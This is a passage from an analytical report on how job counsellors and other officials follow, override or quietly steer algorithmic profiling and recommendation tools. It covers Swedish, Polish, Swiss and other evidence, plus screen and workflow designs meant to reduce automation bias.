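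Rambjer inferred most of the counsellors' final choices from later events, because the service's data had no field for them. A recommendation to search alone counted as overridden if the person started a programme within three months. A recommendation of intensive support counted as overridden if no programme started in that time, though the person might have been on a waiting list or found a job first. The 13.5% is therefore only an estimate of how often the outcome differed from the recommendation, whereas the Polish figure counts changes that staff entered in the software.

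Counsellors who moved someone out of job-search assistance had to record a reason, usually in their own words. Rambjer read and classified these reasons and checked how many of the people moved had full-time work within six months. She compared the results with 55.6%, her estimate of the rate for jobseekers assigned at random to search alone.

| Reason for letting the person search alone | People | Found full-time work |
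|---|---|---|
| Already working to some degree, or about to start a job | 1,164 | 79% |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | 62% |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | 38% |
| Already getting help from a body run by employers and unions | 295 | 39% |
| Declined the programme | 195 | 24% |

Nearly three-quarters of these people had a job, a seat on a board or help from elsewhere. Under the service's guidelines, such circumstances could make a person ineligible for a programme, so in many of the overrides the counsellor was applying a rule that the tool did not take into account rather than disagreeing with its prediction.

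The 502 people with a "good chance" are the best test of the counsellors' own predictions, and they beat the benchmark by about seven percentage points. But the benchmark comes from a wider group, and these cases came from only a few dozen counsellors. Those counsellors may have been unusually good at predicting, or unusually careful because they had to give a reason.

Rambjer also compared people just above and just below the score at which the recommendation changed. The two groups were almost identical except for the recommendation, so if counsellors had deferred to the tool, the share assigned to search alone should have jumped at that score. Instead, it changed smoothly. In borderline cases, the recommendation seems to have made no difference to counsellors' assignments.

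This is fairly strong evidence against automation bias in those cases, although delays in starting programmes could also have blurred a jump. Counsellors followed the other 91% of recommendations to search alone, and the evidence suggests that they would probably have made many of the same choices without a tool.

### Did the overrides help people find work?

Rambjer distinguishes between giving programme places to the people least likely to find work alone and giving them to those whose chances would improve most. Suppose one jobseeker has a 20% chance of finding work alone and 25% with a course, while another has 50% alone and 70% with the course. The first is in greater need, but the second would gain more. Ranking people by risk serves both aims only if the benefit of a programme falls steadily as people's own chances rise. The Swedish tool predicts only the chance of finding work, so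 even if its predictions were perfect, a counsellor could in principle improve on it by noticing who would gain most.

To judge whether counsellors did so, Rambjer needed to compare similar jobseekers who met different counsellors. The booking system made this possible. Jobseekers had no personal counsellor and chose a time slot online without knowing whom they would meet. The service distributed the slots among counsellors in no systematic way. As a check, Rambjer tested whether jobseekers' age, education, country of birth and other characteristics were related to their counsellor's override rate. There was practically no relationship, although the same characteristics were strongly related to the tool's score.

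#### Reaching the people in greatest need

If counsellors send the people with the worst prospects to programmes, those left to search alone should do well. So Rambjer compared the employment rate among people whom counsellors left to search alone with what the rate would have been if the tool had chosen the same share of jobseekers to search alone.

Nobody knows how the people in programmes would have fared alone. Rambjer estimated this by comparing counsellors who place fewer people in programmes with those who place more. Suppose one counsellor leaves 80% of her jobseekers to search alone and 60% of those find work, while another leaves 90% and 58% of those find work. Extending the line through these two points to a counsellor who leaves everybody to search alone gives 56%, an estimate of how the whole group would do without programmes. Repeating this for people above each possible cut-off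 in the tool's score shows how well the tool would have selected them.

Counsellors did 1.3 percentage points worse than the tool, and only 20% of them did better. Counsellors overall still beat random selection by about half a point according to the paper's table, but did worse than random according to a sentence in its text. The tool's advantage over random selection was also small, at 1.8 points. It would have been 2.8 points if the service had used the raw score without thresholds that changed with the length of unemployment, so the thresholds reduced the tool's advantage by almost as much as the counsellors' overrides did.

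#### Total employment

Counsellors might have accepted a worse match with need in order to help people who would benefit more. In that case, total employment should have risen. Rambjer tested this with a regression:

employment = β₀ + β₁ × override rate + β₂ × share recommended to search alone + error

The override rate here is the counsellor's rate in all her other cases, so the jobseeker's own case cannot affect it. The other share also comes from her other cases and is adjusted for chance differences in what the tool recommended to each counsellor's clients.

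For full-time work within six months, β₁ was −0.105. Jobseekers whose counsellor overrides at the average rate of 13.5% would therefore have an employment rate about 1.4 percentage points lower (0.105 × 13.5) than those whose counsellor never overrides. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 2.4 points. Within twelve months, the estimated loss was about 0.7 points and no longer statistically significant, with a range from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 0.7. Earnings were about 3% lower over both periods.

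Most of the loss came from whom the counsellors chose for programmes rather than how many people they sent. Part of the early loss could be temporary, because people attending a course have less time to look for work. Rambjer found a similar but slightly smaller effect after leaving out people who were still in a programme. Vocational training may also take more than a year to help people find work, and the data end too soon to show such an effect.

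The estimate relies on three assumptions. First, jobseekers must have met counsellors effectively at random, which the checks support. Second, a counsellor's habit of overriding must affect the decision in a given case, which it clearly did. Third, counsellors who override often must not affect employment in some other way. This is more plausible in Sweden than in most countries, because private providers give the practical help and a separate unit monitors job search. But counsellors also choose the particular programme and can arrange extra follow-up meetings, and the habit of overriding was not randomly assigned to them. If frequent overriders were also worse at choosing programmes, the estimate would wrongly attribute some of the resulting harm to the overrides. Rambjer checked this and found no significant relationship.

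The comparison of need also requires assuming that the straight line fits well enough to extend to 100%. Counsellors left between 71% and 97% of people to search alone, so the extension is fairly short.

It remains unclear which overrides caused the harm. Moving someone into a programme seemed to reduce employment and moving someone out seemed to increase it, but neither estimate was precise enough to rely on. Forbidding all overrides might also have stopped useful ones, such as letting someone with a new job skip a course.

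#### Natives and immigrants

The tool recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden. Rambjer argues that the gap was larger than the difference in their job prospects justified. Counsellors closed most of the gap, mainly by sending more Swedish-born people to programmes. In the end, they sent 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of people born in Sweden.

She concludes that this fairer distribution reduced employment among natives but did not affect immigrants. At an average override rate, the reduction for natives was about 1.6 percentage points within six months, which is statistically significant. The estimate for immigrants was also negative but much less certain, and the two estimates are too close to show that the effects differed. The counsellors also made things fairer only if a place in a programme is an advantage, and the employment results make that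 doubtful for at least some of the people they moved.

#### Better counsellors

Some counsellors were better than the tool at selecting people by need. Within six months, 42.7% of their clients had full-time work, compared with 37.5% of the other counsellors' clients. The comparison is partly circular, since Rambjer identified the better counsellors by how many of their clients found work when searching alone, and most clients searched alone. The better counsellors overrode the tool slightly less often than the others, in 12.2% of cases against 13.9%. They did not have significantly more experience, so the confidence that Assadi and Lundin found among senior staff may not reflect better judgement.

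Rambjer's paper is a draft from October 2025, and some of its figures and sample sizes are inconsistent. A related project at Sweden's Institute for Evaluation of Labour Market and Education Policy could produce firmer results. Fredriksson and Rambjer describe the project in *Prediction versus discretion*. They set out the same questions about need and total employment and plan to compare groups such as women and men, but they give no results.

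In April 2023, counsellors stopped needing permission to put someone in job-search assistance. Later data could show whether the committee had been blocking good overrides or bad ones, but the service replaced the model in the same month, so the effects of the two changes will be hard to separate.

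## Counsellors who ignore the tool or steer its result

An override rate counts only recorded disagreements. A counsellor's disagreement goes unrecorded if she enters answers that lead to the recommendation she wants, because she then has nothing to override. She can also ignore the tool when choosing support if the service doesn't ask her to accept or reject its advice. Interviews with Polish counsellors show how they could influence the result, and a randomised pilot in Switzerland tested whether counsellors paid attention to statistical advice when they didn't have to.

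### Fitting an answer to the list

One question in the Polish interview asked what the person was ready to do to improve their chances of finding work. The possible answers included moving house, commuting for more than an hour and a half each way, taking a job below their qualifications, working without a contract, going abroad, and not being ready to do anything. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out that people are likely to attach conditions to their answers. Someone might agree to commute for three hours a day, but only for good pay, and the counsellor then had to decide quickly whether that counted as readiness.

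An experienced counsellor said that the question about moving for work caused a lot of trouble and that she had to explain it at length and "steer" the conversation. She was probably trying to help people understand, but her choice of words could affect their answers. More people will say yes if asked about moving for a well-paid job than if asked about leaving their family and moving. Counsellors may also have skipped questions when they thought they knew the answer, and the software stored a guess in the same form as a real reply.

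The list of obstacles to finding work had no entry for homelessness, and counsellors dealt with this in three ways. One counsellor picked whichever entry seemed closest. If a man's only problem was that he had no registered address, she chose "too much competition", because employers preferred people who had one. If she thought the problem was personal hygiene, she chose "lack of job search skills and self-presentation". A counsellor at another office looked for a related difficulty that was on the list, such as poor health or not being convinced of the need to work. The third approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in profile III, whatever the score.

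The same man could therefore look unlucky in one office's records and unwilling to work in another's. He couldn't correct either version, because jobseekers did not see which answers the counsellor had ticked. Under the third approach, his homelessness decided his profile without appearing in the questionnaire. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska don't say how counsellors got that result. The ministry counted an override if they changed the profile afterwards, but an accepted result if they chose answers that carried more points.

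### Discretion without a record

Before 2014, counsellors chose whom to help from legally defined priority groups, and anyone could check whether a person belonged to one. After the reform, the law named the three profiles but left the sorting to the algorithm. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska note that discretion normally means the room that legal rules leave to an official, so an outsider can compare the decision with the rules. When a counsellor decided that a conditional promise to commute counted as readiness, an outsider had no legal rule to compare that decision with.

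Counsellors also kept one visible decision, whether to accept or change the profile, for which the ministry required a typed reason and added an on-screen warning. They could enter the sixteen answers without giving a reason or seeing a warning. The ministry had wanted to limit counsellors' discretion, but they now exercised much of it at a stage of the interview that the ministry could not see.

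Entering a different answer also took much less effort than an override. In the earlier comparison, a counsellor who thought a correction was worth 20 minutes of her time had to be more than 30% sure that the profile was wrong before overriding it. If choosing another answer takes half a minute and nobody will ask about it, she needs to be only slightly more than 2.5% sure (0.5 ÷ 20). These invented numbers leave out any reluctance to record something false. That reluctance would be strong for an outright lie, but weak when two answers are equally fair summaries of what the jobseeker said.

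Counsellors could steer a result only within limits. No set of interview answers could put the hypothetical woman with 57 points in profile I, but interpreting one of her remarks differently would put her in profile III. A counsellor who wanted a particular profile also needed some idea of which answers carried the most points. The ministry refused to publish the scoring, but a counsellor who had done hundreds of interviews could probably guess some of it.

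There is little evidence about how often counsellors deliberately steered the result. In their 2022 article, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that counsellors worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it, and treat these workarounds as a difference between individual counsellors. Most of the examples in their earlier article involve people doing their best with a bad list, which could also change the result, but without anyone aiming for a particular profile.

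Even a little steering would make the Polish override rate understate how often counsellors altered the outcome. Suppose that, among 1,000 jobseekers, counsellors openly changed six profiles and adjusted the answers of another 30. The override rate would be 0.6%, but counsellors would have altered the outcome in 3.6% of cases. A reviewer who reread the files would miss the 30, because the recorded answers and the profile would match. The ministry could have looked for an unusual number of people with totals just above or just below a cut-off. But steering would leave this pattern only if counsellors knew the scoring well, and jobseekers who had found the questionnaire online could produce it too.

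Practice differed between offices, and workload may be part of the reason. The counsellor who recorded "too much competition" worked at the understaffed office, where interviews took about seven minutes. The counsellor who looked for a related difficulty, which takes longer, worked at another office. At the office whose manager talked of "picking raisins", staff could use the legal exception for profile I, so they had less need to alter anyone's answers. But the evidence for each practice comes from only one or two interviews. The third approach also came from the understaffed office, so methods could vary within an office too.

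### A Swiss experiment with no obligation to listen

In Switzerland, counsellors could openly disregard the tool because nobody had asked them to accept or reject its results. The State Secretariat for Economic Affairs piloted it from May or June to December 2005 in 21 employment offices around Basel, Bern, Geneva, St Gallen and Zurich. One reason for the pilot was Lechner and Smith's finding that Swiss counsellors chose programmes about as well as chance. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes the pilot in detail.

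This system estimated how much each type of help would benefit each person, which the Polish, Austrian and Swedish tools did not do. The researchers built it from the records of about 460,000 people who registered as jobseekers between 2001 and 2003. For every client, it predicted the number of months in stable employment over the next year if they started a language course, a computer course, a subsidised work placement or one of several other programmes, or if they joined no programme for the time being. A job counted as stable if it lasted at least three months. The system updated its predictions every two weeks.

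Counsellors saw the predictions on a website, with the best options in green and the worst in red. For one example client, the system predicted 6.7 months of stable work with no programme, 6.1 with a computer course and 2.7 with a job-search course. It listed both no programme and the computer course as best, because the difference between them was not reliable. The researchers advised counsellors to choose from the best group and to slightly prefer the option with the highest prediction. Counsellors had a one-hour introduction and remained completely free to decide.

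Within each office, the researchers randomly gave about half the regular counsellors (146) access to the website and left 137 without it. They randomised counsellors rather than jobseekers because a counsellor who saw predictions for some of her clients might apply what she learned to the others. They also calculated predictions for the control group's clients without showing them to anyone, which let them measure how often counsellors would match the system's advice by coincidence.

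Counsellors' choices matched the system's top suggestion for 12% of clients in both the group with access and the control group. If any option in the best group counts as a match, the figure was 29% in both groups. These equal rates suggest that counsellors took practically none of the advice, although without a control group the 29% could have been mistaken for advice taken.

One reason is that they seldom looked. Counsellors with access opened the predictions for only 37% of their clients, and 21 of them never opened any. Behncke and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect of viewing a prediction:

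effect of viewing = (match rate with access − match rate without access) / share of clients whose predictions the counsellor viewed

If viewing had led counsellors to take the advice in an extra 10% of the cases where they opened the prediction, the match rate in the group with access would have been 3.7 percentage points higher (0.37 × 10). This assumes that access made no difference to clients whose predictions the counsellor never opened. Among clients already registered when the pilot began, the estimated effect was zero on both definitions. Among later arrivals it was slightly negative, but not statistically significant overall.

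A few regional results differ. In Zurich, viewing seemed to increase matches by about ten points among already registered clients who went on to a programme, but Behncke and colleagues treat this estimate cautiously because it leaves out everyone who got no programme. In Basel, one estimate for newcomers was significantly negative. With so many estimates, a couple of odd results are to be expected.

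The typical counsellor in St Gallen viewed the predictions for 54% of clients, yet matches were no more common there than in the control group. Counsellors in Geneva opened fewer than 1% of predictions on average. The Geneva offices were testing a separate profiling tool at the same time, and staff changes seem to have upset the random allocation, so Behncke and colleagues left Geneva out of most of the analysis, including the match rates above.

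### Why the Swiss counsellors paid no attention

Behncke and colleagues compared the system's suggestions with what counsellors did, and ruled out the possibility that counsellors ignored the system because they already agreed with it. The table shows how often the system's top suggestion was "no programme for now" for clients in the group with access, and how many clients in each group received no programme.

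| Region | System's top suggestion was no programme | No programme received, counsellor with access | No programme received, counsellor without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel | 21% | 69% | 67% |
| Bern | 10% | 65% | 64% |
| St Gallen | 12% | 62% | 59% |
| Zurich | 8% | 70% | 69% |

The system suggested programmes far more often than counsellors did. Its predictions did not factor in programme costs, and offices may not have had enough places to follow its suggestions. In Bern, following every top suggestion would have put nine out of ten clients in a programme. Counsellors therefore probably had to disregard some suggestions. A shortage of places does not fully explain the disregard, however, because even among clients who did get a programme, it matched the system's suggestion in only 27% of cases when counsellors had access to the system and 26% when they did not.

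The counsellors' choices seem to have been almost unrelated to the system's predictions. In Bern, 10% of clients received the top suggestion, and the published shares imply that about 10% would have received it if counsellors had assigned the same mix of programmes at random.

Behncke and colleagues suggest that counsellors may have been too confident in their own experience, or unwilling to cooperate with a tool that could restrict their freedom if the government introduced it everywhere. Frontline staff in Canada reacted in the second way to a similar system that their employment service developed between 1994 and 1999. They saw it as a threat to their jobs, and their resistance, along with worries about data security, stopped the project before anyone tried it in the field.

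Different aims could also have played a part. The Swiss system counted months of stable work over one year. But in a survey of Swiss counsellors, about 40% said their main goal for clients with few qualifications was to improve the client's personal situation, while 35% named long-term employment and 25% a quick return to work. A prediction about jobs is of little use to a counsellor who wants to give an isolated client some company and routine.

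The result is more striking because the researchers had excluded counsellors who said beforehand that they did not want to take part. But the pilot lasted only about seven months, and counsellors had no record of successful predictions to persuade them. A longer trial might have won some over, though counsellors opened predictions less often as the pilot went on.

The pilot can't show whether counsellors were wrong to ignore the advice, because too few followed it to test whether it helped people into work. The researchers suggest paying counsellors bonuses for compliance in future pilots to make that test possible.

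*Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) compared ways of selecting jobseekers for counselling in Flanders: by algorithm, by the jobseekers themselves, and by counsellors. It found that counsellors appeared to have valuable private information about jobseekers that the risk score lacked, so a Flemish counsellor could have a good reason to depart from the score. This doesn't show that the Swiss counsellors had a good reason, since they were judging which programme would work best rather than who needed counselling.

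### Portugal and France

*Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2020) uses several research methods to study counsellors in Portugal who assign support with the help of a risk score. It describes counsellors as detached from the decision or attached to it. Roughly, a detached counsellor treats the choice as made by the system, while an attached one treats it as her own. Both might follow the same recommendation, but the attached counsellor seems more likely to notice when it is wrong.

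Zejnilović and colleagues conclude that adding an algorithm to human judgement makes the promised benefits, such as equal treatment, complicated to achieve. The design of a score may also affect whether counsellors find it useful. DSSG's *Predicting long-term unemployment in Portugal* describes a data-science project with the Portuguese service, whose model rated each person as high, medium or low risk at registration. The project aimed to build a score that would change over time. A counsellor who meets someone after six months has good reason to give little weight to a risk category assigned at registration.

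Delpierre, Demazière and El Fatihi (2024), in *The stealth legitimization of a controversial policy tool*, used interviews and documents from the French employment service to study how a profiling tool becomes acceptable before counsellors use it. They found that acceptance grew out of technical and political changes to the tool and wider changes to how the service was organised and managed.

The French study calls this process "professional rationalization" and argues that it is powerful, and perhaps irreversible, because it changes the advisers before the tool arrives. If a service has spent years teaching its staff to sort clients into standard categories, a computer's sorting will look to them like ordinary professional practice. They might then follow its recommendations without feeling any pressure and without being especially inclined to trust machines. The study traces how acceptance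 came about inside the organisation but does not measure how often advisers followed the tool, so it suggests a possible cause of compliance but does not test it.

### Why some counsellors comply and others don't

Only the Polish, Swedish and Swiss cases include figures on what counsellors did. The table compares them, with a separate row for each of the two Swedish tools.

| Tool | Stakes for the jobseeker | Effort to disagree | Monitoring | Staff's view of the tool | What counsellors did |
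|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 2014–2019 | Profile III closed the regular programmes | Typed reason | Software recorded every change, and the ministry counted them | Many job centres called it useless | Changed 0.58% of results in the early count |
| Sweden, from 2012 | Access to early help | Written reason | Most managers wanted staff to follow the tool | Senior staff trusted their own judgement more | 36% said they followed it in fewer than half of cases |
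| Sweden, 2022 | Access to private providers' help | Ranged from nothing to a committee's approval | Committee or recorded reason for some departures | Some counsellors couldn't tell what had decided the result | Departed in an estimated 13.5% of cases |
| Switzerland, 2005 | None directly | None | Researchers logged each viewing | Counsellors apparently preferred their own judgement | Chose as if they had no tool |

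The contrast between Poland and Switzerland comes partly from what happened when a counsellor did nothing. The Polish software's profile stood unless she changed it, while the Swiss system's advice had no effect unless she opened the website and acted on it. A counsellor who ignored both would accept every result in Poland and follow no advice in Switzerland, so the two services could have reported opposite behaviour even if their staff were equally busy and sceptical.

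A difference in effort also fits this contrast, but it doesn't explain why Swedish counsellors departed from their 2012 tool so much more readily than Polish counsellors did from theirs, since both had to write a reason. Perhaps the Swedish counsellors minded the writing less or expected less trouble afterwards.

Monitoring alone doesn't explain the pattern either. It probably also matters whether the person who reads the record can make trouble for the counsellor. The Swiss researchers recorded every time a counsellor opened a prediction, but they were not her superiors and had no say over her career. In Poland, the ministry could see the records, and a counsellor could imagine her director asking about them.

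Perceived usefulness is a poor general explanation for why counsellors follow a tool, because Polish counsellors complied with one that many of them disliked. It may matter more when counsellors can choose whether to use the tool. A Swiss counsellor with a low opinion of the system might not open the website for that reason alone, whereas a Polish counsellor with the same opinion still had a profile on her screen and had to fill in a form if she disagreed with it.

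High stakes could make a counsellor more or less likely to change a result. She may take more trouble over one that closes off training, but she may also expect harder questions if she changes it. In Poland, counsellors rarely altered the result even though profile III had serious consequences for jobseekers. A few may have prevented that profile by choosing different answers.

These cases are too few to separate the explanations. Even if each of the four features in the table raised or lowered compliance by a fixed amount, we would have to estimate five quantities, the four effects and the starting level, from only four observations. The tools also date from different years and gave different kinds of advice. The figures in the last column aren't on one scale, since they come from software records, counsellors' memories, later events in jobseekers' files and a comparison with a control group.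 Steering would make the Polish figure too low by an unknown amount.

Comparisons within one service avoid many of these problems. Under Sweden's 2022 rules, the same counsellors, using the same tool, made thousands of departures from its result that needed no permission and none that needed a committee's approval. They may have had other reasons for preferring the first kind, but such a large difference is hard to explain without the approval requirement.

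## Screens and working rules that make disagreement easier or harder

An employment service can change the wording and order of information on a counsellor's screen, or the paperwork for an override, without changing the tool's predictions. These choices are hard to test one at a time because governments usually introduce a tool, its wording and its paperwork together. Some of the best evidence therefore comes from courts and hospitals.

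### A score or a recommendation

A score estimates how likely something is, and a recommendation adds a judgement about what to do at that level of risk. Two services could agree that someone has a 25% chance of finding work but disagree about whether to recommend a training course.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses bail decisions in Kentucky to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. When the police arrest someone there, a court officer phones a judge, who decides within minutes whether the person must put up money to be released. Under the scoring system in force from March 2011, the officer rated the defendant's risk by adding up points for such things as missed court dates and pending cases. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer could tell the judge the level, but not the points.

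In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The scoring stayed the same, so judges who already used the risk levels learned nothing new about any defendant.

The recommendation was much more lenient than the judges had been. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing people without money bail in only 32% of cases. To match that rate, the state would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4.

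Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions. Releases without money bail rose by 50% in the low-risk and moderate-risk groups, relative to the high-risk group. Some of this increase may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges were already considering it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other cases, the recommendation alone increased releases without money bail by 30–40% near the boundary between moderate and high risk. For example, a release rate of 20% would rise to 26–28%.

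Albright also looked at people who faced only minor charges and had none of the risk factors. Judges need little help from a tool to see that these people are low risk, yet the rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points in this group too.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes some mistakes less costly to the judge. In a simplified version of the model, a judge requires money when

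*m* × *c* > *d* × *j*

Here *m* is the chance that the defendant will miss court or be rearrested if released without money bail, and *c* is the damage this would do to the judge's reputation. *d* is the chance that requiring money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and *j* is the downside for the judge of jailing someone.

Suppose *m* is 20%, *c* is 10, *d* is 50% and *j* is 3. Release then has an expected loss of 2 and requiring money has an expected loss of 1.5, so the judge requires money. Now suppose the state recommends release, and the judge can tell critics that the decision followed official guidance. If this reduces *c* to 7, the expected loss from release falls to 1.4 and the judge chooses release, even though the judge's opinion of the defendant hasn't changed.

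A counsellor could reason the same way about a jobseeker the tool places in a low-support group. If he is still unemployed a year later, she can point to the tool if she followed it, but must defend her own judgement if she didn't.

The evidence for blame is anecdotal. Albright mentions New York judges who routinely said in court that the law had forced them to release people. Kentucky's judges may instead have given weight to the recommendation because the legislature had made it. Judges who departed from it also had to give a reason, although a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough. The 30–40% could therefore combine blame, authority and the small effort of giving a reason. A recommendation from a software company might have less influence.

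The judges also kept considerable independence. A 50% increase from about a third means they still required money or ordered detention in roughly half of the cases where the state recommended release. An older brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), a US legal organisation, found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. The finding on incarceration is compatible with Albright's result, because a defendant who would have paid the money goes home either way.

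A job centre could show counsellors only the score, but each counsellor would then choose her own threshold, and the service would lose some of the consistency it wanted from the tool. It could instead show the recommendation with the score and the nearest threshold, so that counsellors can recognise borderline cases. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a review by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, similarly recommends confidence scores. It describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. Confidence scores might help with this, but a wrong suggestion can also have a high confidence score.

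### Who has to write a reason

Poland required a typed reason for changing a profile but none for accepting one. The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, has a similar rule for IPIC ("Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases"), a tool that recommends migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, based on internal documents the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom-of-information requests, reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Officials also have more time to reverse a rejection than an acceptance, which favours the tool's recommendation.

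Privacy International fears that officials with targets and a backlog will rubber-stamp the recommendations. The design makes this a reasonable prediction, but only evidence of how officials behave could confirm it.

In a reply quoted by the ICO, the UK's information regulator, the Home Office said that IPIC makes recommendations only for "interventions", and that its rules play no part in decisions to grant immigration bail, set bail conditions or order removals. Privacy International, however, reports that the training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions and deportations. Both accounts could be accurate if IPIC prompts an official to look at someone's bail conditions and the official then decides separately what they should be.

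The Home Office also told the ICO that it checks the tool's data and rules every year on a random sample. This check could find a faulty rule but wouldn't show whether officials read a recommendation before accepting it. Privacy International has since taken the dispute to the regulator. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed in August 2025, covers IPIC and a second tool.

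The invented figures from the Polish comparison can illustrate the effect of requiring a written reason for accepting a profile as well as for overriding it. In that example, overriding took the counsellor three minutes of writing and brought expected trouble from supervisors equivalent to another three, while correcting a wrong profile was worth 20 minutes. She therefore overrode a profile only if she was more than 30% sure that it was wrong (6 ÷ 20). If accepting also took three minutes of writing, only the expected trouble would count against overriding, and she would override above 15% (3 ÷ 20).

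With ten interviews a day, the extra writing would take the counsellor almost half an hour, and she might soon paste in the same sentence every time. The table compares this rule with two that take less time, in which the software picks cases at random after she has chosen.

| When she must write a reason | Writing time per acceptance, on average | Writing time per override, on average | How sure she must be that the profile is wrong |
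|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only | 0 min | 3 min | More than 30% |
| Every case | 3 min | 3 min | More than 15% |
| A random tenth of all cases | 0.3 min | 0.3 min | More than 15% |
| Every override and a random tenth of acceptances | 0.3 min | 3 min | More than 28.5% |

If counsellors must give a reason in a random tenth of all cases, overriding the tool takes no more effort than accepting its result, and the extra work is small. But the service then loses the reasons for nine in ten overrides, which an auditor would probably want most. If it instead requires a reason for every override and a few acceptances, the difference in effort is nearly as large as when only overrides need a reason.

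These figures depend on the assumption that the act of writing a reason discourages the counsellor from disagreeing. The Kentucky judges also had to give reasons only when they departed from the recommendation, yet they departed from it in about half of the cases. However, they needed only a few spoken words, and judges are used to defending their decisions. A job centre could accept equally short reasons, but it would be harder to give counsellors a judge's independence.

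### Judging before seeing the advice

A counsellor who sees the recommendation first may look for facts that fit it. The service could ask her to record her own choice before showing her the tool's result. The EDPS says some hospitals encourage radiologists to make an initial judgement before they see the computer's, and argues that this can reduce automation bias. It also advises auditors to check whether the delay helps in the particular service, which is sensible because a method that works for reading scans may not work for interviews.

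Recording the first judgement would also help to separate deference from real agreement. Suppose a counsellor's recorded first choice matches the tool's in 80 of 100 cases. In the other 20, she switches to the tool's choice 18 times and keeps her own twice. Her override rate is only 2%, but the service now knows she had independently reached the same result in 80 of the 98 cases where she accepted the tool's choice. If a later review finds that the tool was right in 14 of the 18 cases where she switched and her first choice was right in the other four, her deference was mostly justified.

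The extra step takes time, and a counsellor who has committed herself to an answer may defend it against better advice. That would be a serious drawback in a service whose staff already ignore a good tool. She might also learn to predict the tool's result and enter it as her own choice to avoid explaining a difference. A service could limit the stubbornness by asking for a first judgement in only a sample of cases, but it would be harder to detect counsellors who were predicting the result.

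Another approach is to have two people judge the same case. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential version, in which the second official reviews the first one's decision, from a parallel version, in which neither knows what the other decided. If each independently notices half of the tool's errors, together they will notice 75%. They will notice fewer if both see the recommendation first and it misleads them in the same way. In the sequential version, the second official may also defer to the first. Either version takes a second official's time, so a busy job centre could probably use it only for decisions with serious consequences, such as refusing someone all training.

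### Explanations

An explanation should help a counsellor notice when a recommendation rests on something false or irrelevant, but it can also make a bad recommendation more convincing. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. Some descriptions came with a computer's recommendation and an explanation. When the recommendation was wrong and the explanation was limited but easy to understand, clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often.

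Other research from the same period conflicts on this point. The EDPS cites Bansal and colleagues (2021) as evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) as evidence that good ones can reduce it, especially when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people stand to gain from being right. Simple explanations therefore seem to have helped in one experiment and done harm in another.

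The difference may depend on whether an explanation gives people something they can check. Suppose a screen shows that a man has a low score mainly because he has been out of work for 14 months. If he has told the counsellor that he spent those months caring for his mother, she can see what the tool has missed. If the screen lists his age and postal area instead, she may find the explanation plausible but has nothing to compare it with. The Swedish list of factors was even less helpful, because it didn't show whether a factor raised or lowered the person's chances.

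Even an explanation that exposes a fault may not change the decision. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a European Commission experiment in which hiring and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Those with an AI system saw plus and minus signs beside each characteristic, so the discriminatory system could show two plus signs for a man's sex and two minus signs for a woman's. The researchers also told participants that relying on this system might lead them to discriminate, but participants followed it as readily as the fair one.

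Participants had a financial reason to follow the discriminatory system. Those in the hiring task earned more if the applicant they chose had done well in an arithmetic test. The discriminatory hiring model was 91% accurate in the researchers' own checks, compared with 85% for the fair one. A participant who cared mainly about the payment might knowingly have accepted the discrimination. The experiment doesn't show whether explanations help or do harm, because both systems had them.

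The warning told participants about the problem but not what to do about it, and they later asked for better guidance. A job centre could give more specific instructions, such as to disregard the length of unemployment when someone has been caring for a relative. But each such rule would cover only a problem the service had already noticed.

### Pauses and time limits

A forced pause, during which the counsellor can't enter an answer, makes it less tempting to accept the tool's advice without checking it. If a proper check takes five minutes, skipping it normally saves five minutes, but with a one-minute pause it saves only four, because she has to wait anyway.

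A one-minute pause, however, would have lengthened the average Polish profiling interview by 19%, or taken a minute away from the questions if appointments stayed the same length. A pause also achieves little if the counsellor has nothing to check during it. Prompting her to ask the jobseeker whether the recommendation has missed anything would be more useful.

The EDPS advises organisations to allow enough time for review and cites an older paper by Cummings (2017), which argues that time pressure makes automation bias worse in aviation. Time alone isn't enough if managers reward speed, because staff would probably use any extra minutes to process more cases. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and matched tax records with welfare claims to find overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but their targets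 emphasised how many they issued, and many staff passed notices on without a proper review.

Planted errors address a different problem, that people stop looking for mistakes they rarely find. In airport-style X-ray screening of luggage, software sometimes inserts a fictional threat into the image and immediately shows staff whether they caught it. The EDPS recommends similar exercises for people who oversee automated decisions. A counsellor who handled 50 cases a week with a tool that was wrong in 5% of them would meet two or three errors a week. Adding five practice files with planted mistakes would triple that number. The service would also learn how many known errors she catches, which it can seldom learn from real cases.

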